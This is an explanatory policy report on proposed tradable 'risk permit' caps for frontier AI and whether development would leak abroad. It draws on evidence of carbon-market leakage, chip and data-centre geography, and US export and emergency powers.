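# Leakage of frontier AI development out of a national catastrophic-risk permit cap

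## What is a risk permit cap, and what would it mean for it to leak?

A risk permit cap is a proposed regulation under which a government limits the total probability of catastrophe that artificial intelligence (AI) developers may impose in a year, and requires each developer to hold tradable permits for its share. The idea comes from carbon markets, which limit greenhouse gas emissions in the same way. The cap would apply to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Leakage, a term from climate economics, occurs when a limit in one country pushes the harmful activity into another. For example, if a carbon price leads a steelmaker to shut a furnace in Europe and a furnace elsewhere makes the steel instead, the carbon dioxide still enters the same atmosphere.

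An AI developer under a risk permit cap might likewise train or run its models abroad, or lose customers to foreign rivals that need no permits. No country has adopted such a cap, so nobody has measured how much one would leak. The available evidence is two decades of experience with carbon and a shorter record of how AI companies and their users have behaved under other restrictions, supplemented by modelling and analogy.

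### Cap-and-trade in a few steps

The European Union has run a carbon market, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), since 2005. According to the European Commission, the regulator caps total emissions from the sources the system covers and lowers the cap every year. It issues allowances up to the cap, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and auctions most of them. Companies then trade allowances among themselves. Once a year, each company reports its emissions and hands in enough allowances to match. A company that hands in too few pays a heavy fine.

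Regulators also give some allowances away to keep firms from moving to places with laxer rules (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026, *AI Cap-and-Trade*). They can base the number of free allowances on a firm's past emissions, or multiply its current output by a benchmark, such as the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant releases per tonne of steel. The benchmark method works only where harm is roughly proportional to output.

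Emissions from the sectors under the EU cap have fallen by more than 50% since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The cap caused only part of that fall, because other changes, such as cheaper wind and solar power, also contributed. Other governments have followed, and *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 such systems in operation in 2025. Carbon taxes and trading systems worldwide cover just over 29% of global emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Leakage is the worry that emissions will shift from sources that face a direct carbon price to sources that don't.

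### The same design with catastrophe as the unit

Where an emissions permit covers a tonne of emissions, a risk permit would give its holder the right to impose one unit of estimated catastrophe probability in a year. A convenient unit is one in a million, so a developer whose models have an estimated one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe this year would need 100 permits. The government would decide how many permits exist, assessors would estimate each developer's risk, and developers could trade permits. At the end of the year, each developer would surrender enough permits to match its estimate. A developer could reduce the number of permits it needs by guarding its models better against theft, restricting who uses them, delaying a release or training a less capable model.

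A hypothetical example shows how trading lowers the cost of meeting a cap. Two developers each impose 500 units of risk. The government caps the total at 600 and gives each developer 300 permits free. The first developer can cut risk for $1 million a unit, and the second for $5 million. If each must cut 200 units on its own, the total cost is $1.2 billion. If they can trade, the first developer cuts 400 units and sells 200 permits to the second, which cuts nothing. Total risk is still 600 units, but the cost of cutting it falls to $400 million.

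Suppose permits in the same example trade at $3 million each. The developer that cuts nothing pays $600 million a year for the 200 permits it lacks, so leakage becomes attractive if it could do the same work abroad for less than $600 million a year extra. If the government had auctioned every permit, the developer would pay $1.5 billion a year to stay. Free allocation therefore helps keep firms in the country, provided their permits lapse when they leave.

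A risk permit cap depends on estimates of risk. Carbon emissions are much easier to estimate, because a regulator can measure or calculate what comes out of a chimney. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judged that limits stated as risk are more principled than limits stated as capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter. A permit denominated in probability would depend more heavily on the risk estimates, because every unit would have a price.

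*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests one way to estimate the risk. It proposes that governments charge AI developers a compulsory fee, priced on their risk, in return for indemnity against catastrophes too large to insure. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, scored with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards honest and careful answers. This scheme is the closest price-based counterpart to a risk permit. It sets a charge without fixing total risk, whereas a cap fixes the total and lets the price vary.

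Risk budgets are already a familiar idea within single companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a total to divide among capabilities, so a firm focused on coding might allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) adds up the permitted risk from a system's data, hardware and models into one budget for the system. Neither approach involves trading or extends beyond one organisation.

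### The nearest proposals

Several people have proposed tradable permits for AI, though with a different unit. Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the computing power ("compute") used in high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, adjusted by a multiplier based on independent evaluations. With a multiplier of 1.5, a run of 100 units would need 150 permits; strong safeguards might reduce that to 80. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. Its appeal is that cloud companies already meter compute and bill for it. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm", and the multiplier is meant to account for the difference, but setting it requires some of the estimation that a compute unit was supposed to avoid.

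The second proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the passage in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and allow free trade in them. The state pays the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production may grow no more than fourfold a year, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

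Plan A deals with leakage by getting the main producers to sign before the cap begins, which is a demanding condition. The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because the United States and China have no obvious basis for dividing it. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to freezing each country's existing number of robots.

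Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme caps the computation that companies use to run their models. It is meant to save energy and help smaller firms compete, not to prevent catastrophes.

None of these is law anywhere, and the history of tradable permits gives little reason to expect quick adoption. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, found that governments rarely use trading outside environmental and natural resource policy. The exceptions include taxi licences and airport landing slots, and few if any other proposals to use it elsewhere became law.

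Current policy in the United States, home to many of the leading developers, does not favor a permit system. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Under the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), called this an "explicit prohibition", which goes further than the text. The order grants no power to require permits, but it leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers alone and does not bind Congress, which could still create a permit system by statute.

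### The leakage rate

Call the country that adopts the cap the capping country, and any country with no cap, or a much looser one, an outside country. The standard measure of leakage comes from the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the work of the United Nations' panel on climate science. Carried over from emissions to risk, it reads:

Leakage rate = (rise in risk outside the capping country) ÷ (cut in risk inside it)

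Suppose a country's developers impose 1,000 units of risk a year, and the country caps this at 600. Developers elsewhere impose 300 units a year before the cap and 400 after it.

| | Before the cap | After the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the capping country | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Outside | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| World | 1,300 | 1,000 | −300 |

The leakage rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. The cap cut risk at home by 400 units, but risk abroad rose by 100, so the world's total fell by 300. Adding the probabilities is an approximation that works when they are small. If the two risks before the cap are independent, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1,299.7 units, not 1,300. At a leakage rate of 100%, the cap would not reduce the world's total risk, and above 100% it would increase it. This example uses 25% for easy arithmetic, but that is close to the 27% average that Chen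 and colleagues found in modelling studies of carbon caps.

Only a rise that the cap causes counts as leakage. The example assumes that outside risk would have stayed at 300 without the cap. If foreign developers were going to reach 350 anyway, the cap caused only 50 of the extra units and the leakage rate is 12.5%. In steel or cement this correction is usually manageable, since output changes slowly. Frontier AI changes a lot from year to year, so a comparison of risk abroad before and after the cap would mostly reflect the general advance of the technology.

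The numerator is also harder to measure than the denominator. A capping country can order its own developers to admit assessors, but it can't compel developers abroad to do the same. An error of up to 100 units in the estimated rise outside could move the 25% figure anywhere between zero and 50%.

Leakage can also be negative. Chen and colleagues describe how a carbon price leads firms to develop cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries without one. A risk permit cap might do the same for safety methods. If foreign developers copied safeguards that were invented because of the cap, and their risk fell from 300 units to 280, the leakage rate would be minus 5%.

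### What can move

The 100 extra units in the example could get abroad by three routes, and they need not travel together.

A developer can move its training, the long computation that produces a model, to another country. It might move its headquarters and researchers too, or keep both at home and rent a data centre abroad for the training run alone. Any dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the finished model or loss of control over it during testing, also move to the new site.

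A company can also change where its model runs. After training, the computers that answer users' requests can be in any country with chips, electricity and a good connection, and most users would never notice where they are. Bornstein and Bedi object that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres would give companies a reason to relocate.

Customers can switch to other models even if no company relocates. If permit costs make the domestic model more expensive, or the developer restricts it to save permits, a software firm in the capping country can subscribe to a foreign model. The firm can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

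How much each route matters depends on what triggers the duty to hold permits. If the trigger is training a model in the capping country, a developer can avoid the duty by training abroad, even if it keeps selling to the same customers. If the trigger is running a model there, the developer can avoid the duty by moving its servers abroad. If the trigger is selling there, the duty would apply wherever the model was trained or run, but it would not cover sales to the rest of the world.

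### Why the location of the risk matters so little

For many kinds of pollution, leakage is a smaller worry for the country that regulates. If a noisy airport moves across the border, the people who lived beside it can sleep, although people in the other country now hear the noise. Carbon dioxide emissions that move abroad still affect the country that regulated them, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet by the same amount wherever it came from.

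Like carbon dioxide, the catastrophes that a risk permit is supposed to cover can do harm far from their source. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which made an early case for licensing frontier AI, was concerned with great physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society "on a global scale". A pathogen designed with a model in one country can spread to others, and an attacker can reach a foreign power grid over the internet. Some disasters, such as an accident at one automated plant, would stay local, and for those the location does matter. For the rest, counting risk from abroad, people in the capping country faced 1,300 units of risk before the cap, not 1,000, and they face 1,000 after it, not 600. People in other countries get the same reduction without capping their own development, which gives those countries a reason to stay outside the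 cap.

### Two differences from carbon

The comparison with carbon fails in two places, one of which is that AI models are easy to copy. A steelmaker that moves abroad must build a furnace, which takes years and a great deal of money, and this slows carbon leakage. A trained model is a file that its owner, or a thief, can copy to another country at almost no cost. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can get it. Anderljung and colleagues listed this rapid spread among their main reasons for regulating frontier models. Running the copy still takes chips and electricity, so hardware limits how much activity can move. But Growiec and colleagues note that AI software can expand almost instantly to fill whatever hardware is available. A country with idle data centres could take in a large amount of activity in days.

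The other difference is that a model's risk does not grow in proportion to its sales. If making each tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a foreign mill that wins orders for another million tonnes adds two million tonnes of emissions, so economists can calculate leakage from trade figures. Sales figures don't allow the same calculation for AI. A foreign developer responsible for 300 units of risk might double its customers and go to only 310, because the model is the same and most of the new users pose little risk. Or it might spend the new revenue on a much more capable model and go to 900. Even a model that nobody has bought can be dangerous if someone steals it or it escapes control in the laboratory.

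Lost market share is a poor guide to leaked risk because it can overstate or understate how much risk has leaked. The tools regulators built for carbon have a similar problem. Benchmarks for free allocation and border charges on each unit sold both require a typical amount of harm per unit of output, which a frontier model may not have.

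## How much have carbon caps leaked?

The EU's carbon market has so far pushed little industry abroad. Two carbon markets in the United States appear to have leaked much more, because power companies can replace local electricity with imports from a neighboring state almost at once. This contrast is more useful for designing a risk permit cap than an average leakage rate, since some parts of AI development are slow to relocate, like a steelworks, while others can move as quickly as electricity purchases.

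### How emissions move

Chen and colleagues sort leakage into five channels. The most familiar is competitiveness. A carbon price raises the costs of the firms that pay it, so they lose sales to foreign rivals. Over time, they may also build their next factory elsewhere, which economists call investment leakage. AI development would leak through this channel if developers moved abroad or lost customers to foreign rivals.

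Emissions can also rise abroad without any firm moving or losing a customer. When a large economy burns less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more, an effect called the energy channel. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the chip market. If a cap led developers at home to buy fewer chips, developers elsewhere might get them more cheaply.

The technology channel works in the opposite direction, because cleaner methods spread to countries without a cap. The income channel arises because carbon pricing changes what people in other countries earn and therefore what they buy. In some models that Chen and colleagues review, this channel reduces emissions abroad, but in another it increases them.

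Internal leakage occurs within the capping country. Governments usually exempt small plants, so production can shift from plants that pay for permits to exempt ones, which may be dirtier. A risk permit cap that applied only above some amount of training compute would create the same incentive, since developers could avoid it by building models just below the threshold.

### What modellers forecast

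Chen and colleagues searched two academic databases in May 2024 and found 79 relevant articles in English. They checked the after-the-fact studies for bias, such as a badly chosen comparison group, and dropped 15 of them. Of the 64 studies left, 41 forecast leakage with a model and 23 measured what happened once a cap was in force. They did not put the modelling studies through the same quality check.

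Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that can be compared. The rates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. They vary so widely that the mean is a poor guide to any particular system, and Chen and colleagues warn against using it that way.

Chen and colleagues ran a regression across 217 estimates from these studies to find out what drives the differences. For every extra 10 percentage points of world emissions under the cap, the forecast leakage rate fell by about 4.7 points. Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through the competitiveness channel drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort, because China has so much heavy industry that could otherwise take the orders. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so a risk permit cap might need fewer members than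 a carbon cap to get a similar benefit.

In these models, border adjustments and subsidies tied to output lowered forecast leakage by about 9 percentage points, but neither eliminated it.

Computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how all the markets in an economy adjust to one another, gave leakage rates about 17 points lower than other models. Many of the others cover only energy or a single heavy industry, where leakage is likely to be worst.

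Surprisingly, higher carbon prices were not associated with more leakage; the estimated effect was slightly negative and close to zero. This is weak evidence that high prices don't increase leakage, because most of the models calculate the price within the simulation. Anything that makes a cap easier to meet or harder to escape can therefore change both the price and the leakage rate.

All of these forecasts depend on an assumption about how readily buyers swap domestic goods for foreign ones. Economists can estimate this for steel from decades of trade data. Anyone modelling leakage from a risk permit cap would have only a few years of data on frontier AI models, which change every few months.

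### What happened to European industry

The after-the-fact studies mostly compare firms, sectors or power plants under a cap with similar ones outside it. Chen and colleagues pooled the results in four groups.

| What the studies measured | Studies pooled | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | No |
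| Emissions moved within a firm | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No |
| Electricity generation outside the cap | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) | No |
| Investment outside the cap | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) | Yes |

These effects are changes in trade, emissions, power output or investment, not leakage rates. A company can open a foreign subsidiary, for example, without moving any emissions to it. The units also differ between studies, so a bigger number in one row does not mean that more carbon leaked.

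Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in trade statistics. They estimated the carbon dioxide released in making traded goods and compared it with what the EU ETS cost each manufacturing sector. If the cap caused leakage, net imports should have grown most in the sectors where it raised costs most. According to their 2017 working paper, they tried four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage with any of them. The test needs costs that differ a lot between sectors, and an early version, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found that they did, with carbon costs ranging from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price.

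Studies of European trade disagree about leakage. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi, 2024) used newer OECD data and found that the EU ETS had raised the carbon content of imports, though Chen and colleagues describe the leakage as small. Leakage can also happen when a factory stays where it is but buys its dirtiest inputs from abroad. *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments* (Wang, 2025) tested for this using sudden jumps in the carbon price around policy announcements, which are unlikely to reflect other changes in the economy. After such a jump, the share of carbon-intensive inputs that European industries bought from eight large emerging economies rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The rise peaked after two years and then faded.

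Multinational companies should be the quickest to move, since they already have sites in several countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014, using emissions the companies reported by region. The EU ETS covers only installations above a certain size, so some companies in the same industries had plants under the cap and others did not. If the cap caused leakage, Europe's share of a company's emissions should have fallen faster at companies with plants under the cap than at those without.

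Companies under the cap cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to companies outside it, with no significant rise elsewhere. To estimate how much leakage their data might have missed, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues took the largest shift abroad that they could not statistically reject, around 1.3 percentage points of a company's emissions a year, and converted it to tonnes. It came to 14% of the reductions the companies had made in Europe, so they ruled out any higher leakage rate. That limit applies only to emissions moved within a company. The method would not detect leakage that occurred because a European firm lost orders to an unrelated Chinese one.

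The pooled evidence of leakage is strongest for investment. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, used confidential central bank records of German companies' holdings abroad. They matched each company under the cap with a very similar one whose plants were slightly too small to be covered, and compared how much the two invested outside the EU. The estimated average effect of the cap was close to zero (−0.2%), but the standard error was about 16 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

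A small group of companies that could move easily, because they had little fixed capital, did respond. Their investment outside the EU rose by 52%, plus or minus 47 percentage points. They were in fairly clean industries such as mechanical engineering and accounted for only 3% of German emissions under the cap, according to MCC's *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy* (2019), a press release from the institute where Koch worked.

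Koch and Basse Mama also found that companies under the cap had increased their number of affiliates outside the EU by 28%, give or take 24 points, which may mean they were preparing to move later. More recently, the Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024) still found no significant evidence that German firms were shifting production to countries with laxer climate policies.

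China's regional pilot markets are the main exception. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which firms covered by the pilots moved emissions to sister companies outside them and redirected investment to other regions and countries. This happened within about three or four years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Firms can presumably move to another Chinese province more easily than from Germany to another continent.

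### What happened to electricity

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps carbon dioxide from power plants in a group of northeastern US states. Neighbouring Pennsylvania and Ohio had no cap in the period studied, but they share power lines with the capped states. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal plants under the cap generated less and gas plants just outside it generated more, even though complying with the cap was cheap.

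An earlier conference paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), describes their method in more detail. They compared changes in capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of the most it could produce, at plants near the cap with changes at plants elsewhere. They also accounted for fuel prices, because gas was getting cheaper and would have displaced some coal anyway. After that adjustment, capacity factors fell by 10 percentage points at coal plants under the cap and rose by 12 points at gas plants in Pennsylvania and 6 points at gas plants in Ohio. This shift required no new construction because the gas plants already had spare capacity.

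In 2015 Maniloff and Fell estimated that between a quarter and a third of the apparent reduction had leaked. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) puts the leakage implied by Maniloff and Fell's final results at about half. Total emissions still fell, because a modern gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant. If the spare capacity in neighbouring areas had been in old coal plants, the same shift in generation could have cancelled the fall in total emissions.

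California tried to prevent this kind of leakage by making importers of electricity hold permits too. The state imports about a third of its power, and suppliers can get around the rule by reshuffling which power they send there. A supplier with both a dam and a coal plant can assign the dam's output to California and sell the coal power to Arizona. California's recorded emissions then fall, even though total emissions are unchanged. Importers who bought power of unknown origin could also declare a default rate of 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is about right for a clean gas plant but far too low for coal. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2019) notes that the regulator banned reshuffling but then published a list of exceptions, which critics thought too generous.

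Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu estimated leakage by pairing power plants in the western United States with plants on other grids that had run at similar levels at the same times of day before the cap. Their estimates of the leakage rate were imprecise, ranging from 41% to 218% for 2013, the cap's first year, and from 17% to 177% for 2016. Their simulation of the same market gave 96% and 83% for those years. Leakage was therefore probably substantial, but it is unclear whether the cap cut the region's power emissions by a useful amount or even raised them.

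Across the pooled studies of both markets, the overall effect on generation outside the caps is not statistically significant (see table). For coal plants alone, the effect is small (0.05) and only just significant. The evidence that electricity leaks more than goods do comes from a handful of American studies, which agree on the direction but differ widely on the amount.

### Why so little industry moved, and whether AI would behave the same way

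Part of the gap between forecasts and measurements comes from what each method can detect. A model of the whole economy includes the effect of cheaper fuel on other countries, but a comparison between two groups of German companies misses it because it reaches both groups. Measured leakage would therefore probably be lower than forecast leakage even if every forecast were right. Studies of a risk permit cap would have the same weakness, since cheaper chips or a stolen model could raise risk elsewhere without showing up in a matched comparison.

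Low prices are the most common explanation for the rest. Permits averaged about €10 a tonne in the period that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, and fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013. Prices have since been far higher, at around €80 in 2022 and 2023, €65 in 2024 and between €60 and €80 in 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Most of the reassuring evidence predates these higher prices. The German environment agency's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) reports that some recent studies find a greater risk of leakage at higher prices. But RGGI and the Chinese pilots leaked even when permits were cheap, so a low price prevents leakage only in activities that are expensive to move.

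A government could keep risk permits cheap by issuing plenty of them, as the EU did with carbon allowances in its early years. Few developers would leave, but the cap would also cut little risk. A cap tight enough to change how companies build and release frontier models would make permits expensive, and the experience of European industry at €10 a tonne is weak evidence of how many developers would leave then.

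Free allocation protected European industry as well. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) puts the share of industrial emissions covered by free allowances at over 90%. Until 2012, carbon-intensive industries received more allowances than they needed, and sold or kept the surplus. The studies therefore measured leakage from a cap that cost many of these firms very little. Free allocation may also have slowed emissions cuts. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, where companies had to buy most of their permits. Cheap wind and solar power explain some of that difference.

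Risk permits could be free too, but dividing them up would be awkward. If the government based each developer's share on its past risk, the most dangerous developers would get the most permits. New companies would get none unless the government reserved some for them.

Sunk capital is a stronger reason for heavy industry to stay. A steelmaker will usually keep running a blast furnace as long as it covers its operating costs, since the money spent building it is gone either way. Koch attributes his German results to relocation being most expensive in the energy-intensive industries the cap targeted. Wang cites two further obstacles to relocation: heavy goods are expensive to transport, and factories benefit from being close to their suppliers and to one another.

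Data centres are also sunk capital, so a developer that owns one at home has a reason to keep using it. But the developer can lease it out and rent computers abroad. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while steel plants last for decades, so AI developers must decide where to put equipment much more often. And AI companies are still building much of the capacity they expect to use. An industry in that position leaks mainly through new investment, the only channel where Chen and colleagues found a significant effect.

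Transport costs offer AI developers almost no protection from distant rivals, whose models can serve the same users from almost anywhere. European cement makers are better protected because cement is heavy and cheap, so the cost of shipping it cancels out a distant rival's savings. Even electricity is less mobile than AI services, since RGGI's leakage could only go to plants on connected power lines.

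Dechezleprêtre and colleagues give a more exact condition for leakage within a company. In their model, a carbon price at home raises a company's emissions abroad only if production in the two places is interchangeable enough. The elasticity of substitution between home and foreign emissions must exceed the elasticity of demand for the company's product. Otherwise the higher cost reduces the company's total sales, and emissions fall in both places. A car maker's German and Brazilian plants may make different models for different buyers, so the condition can easily fail. Two data centres running copies of the same AI model are close to perfect substitutes, so the condition would almost always hold for them.

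### Which parts of AI resemble steel, and which electricity

Leakage was highest in activities that firms could move without abandoning expensive equipment, or whose output customers could get elsewhere at little cost. No one has tested whether this pattern holds for AI under a permit system, so any comparison is inferred from how the technology works.

Training is the part of frontier AI development most like steelmaking. It needs a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity in one place, and few sites can supply both at short notice. A cap would therefore be more likely to change where developers build their next training cluster than to make them abandon existing ones. Unlike steel, though, a trained model costs almost nothing to bring back into the capped country.

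Running a finished model is much more like generating electricity, because an operator can send requests to the cheapest data centre, much as a grid operator calls on the cheapest plant. As in Pennsylvania, spare capacity outside the cap limits how much work can move. It also limits how many customers can switch to a foreign developer's model.

Small companies that adapt existing models have no close equivalent in either industry. They own little equipment and could leave as easily as the German engineering firms did. Those departures hardly mattered for carbon because the firms that left emitted little, while the heavy emitters stayed in Germany. An AI company's risk depends much less on how much equipment it owns. A dozen people with a copy of a powerful model and rented computers could account for a large share of the risk under a cap, and they could move abroad within weeks.

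## Could frontier developers move their training out of reach?

A frontier AI company would find it very hard to leave the United States if the government objected. It could move a training run much more easily, by renting a foreign data centre while its staff stay where they are. Chinese developers have done this for years to use American chips they cannot buy at home. How much training would leak from a risk permit cap therefore depends heavily on whether the permit requirement applies to the computers or to the company using them.

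### Moving the company

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed argument that American developers can't move abroad. It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage completely, and so must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country. The president could block most of that without Congress's approval.

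AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten by executive order. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells it. Smuggling would not work at the scale needed. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while Redwood Research estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions.

"Millions" may be a little high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and newer chips count as more than one. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Oracle owns OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon owns Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana. A developer leaving the country would have to persuade the owner of its chips to break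 American law on its behalf.

The president's other main tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. Redwood Research thinks a court ruling against President Trump's use of the act for tariffs probably doesn't change this, because tariffs are taxes and a block on relocation would be a prohibition.

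A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere. It would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and any international bank that does business in the United States would have to turn it away. The US government could also press chipmakers not to supply it, since they depend on American equipment and software. Redwood Research concludes that a company that left this way would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

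This argument is convincing for a large company that leaves the United States openly and against the president's wishes, but less so for a risk permit cap in general. One reason is that the president has to want to use these powers. Redwood Research infers this willingness from official statements, such as the 2025 AI Action Plan's description of AI dominance as a "national security imperative". But Congress would have to create the cap, and a later president who disliked it could decline to stop anyone leaving.

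The legal barrier to moving trained models abroad has also weakened. Redwood Research assumes that taking a model's parameters abroad would be illegal, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the export classification for model parameters, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The president could restore the classification or use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but that act exempts "information or informational materials", and it is unclear whether the exemption covers trained models.

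Other countries have much less leverage. If Britain alone adopted a cap, Google could shift work from its London laboratory to California without anyone changing employer. Britain has no comparable control over the supply of chips, and the big cloud companies are American.

The argument also barely covers companies that start abroad. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete. That may be true of a dozen people in their first year, but they might catch up later if they had foreign investors and a good open-weight model to build on. They would still need chips that the US government can withhold. This kind of leakage would resemble investment leakage in carbon markets.

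### Where the computers are

Most of the computers suitable for frontier training are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In May 2025, the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of large chip clusters and China for 15%, according to Epoch AI.

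The five largest data centres that Epoch AI knows of are all American. The biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's database relies on satellite images, permits and company statements, which are easiest to find in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), so it could be missing some large foreign sites. It does include DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which at 473 MW ranked fifth in an earlier version.

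Most of the relevant hardware would therefore be in the United States when an American cap took effect. A cap in any other single country except China would cover very little. The European Union as a whole has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

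Companies will build much more capacity over the next few years, and they can choose where. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in ten countries, to find out what makes a location attractive. Over its life, the American version is worth about $10 billion. The model gives these losses from various setbacks:

| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
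| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives disappear | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Upfront tax depreciation disappears | 61 |

Chips account for most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so electricity matters less than one might expect. Speed matters most. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are rough, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the ranking of the factors more than any single number. A 100 MW site is also too small for frontier training today.

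Even so, the model allows a rough comparison with the cost of permits. In the earlier example of two developers, one paid $600 million a year for permits. If losses grow in proportion to size, opening a 1,000 MW data centre a year late would cost about $5.4 billion, or as much as nine years of those permits. The developer would not build in a country where construction is slow just to avoid buying permits. It might well build in the Emirates, where it would face no delay, unless the security risk deterred it. In the model, an Emirati site is worth 7.8% less than an American one if there is a prolonged war in the Gulf.

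Slow assessments under a cap could easily drive away more training than expensive permits would. By the same arithmetic, if assessors took six months to approve a training run and the cluster sat idle meanwhile, the developer would lose around $3.5 billion on a 1,000 MW site. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the developer could use the machines for something else while it waited.

None of this applies to a developer that rents space in an existing data centre. It doesn't have to wait for construction, but it is limited by how much spare capacity it can find.

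### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Computing hardware can move quickly when its owners have no alternative. In mid-2021 China banned bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to earn new coins by solving puzzles. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses data shared by groups of miners to estimate where mining takes place, put China's share of world mining at 44% in May and zero in July. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%.

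World mining capacity fell by 38% in June, as the ban led Chinese miners to switch off their machines. Part of that capacity came back over the next two months, once some of the machines had reached other countries, and the total had passed its old peak by about the end of the year. The ban didn't end mining in China, whose share reappeared at 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had carried on in secret by using foreign internet addresses.

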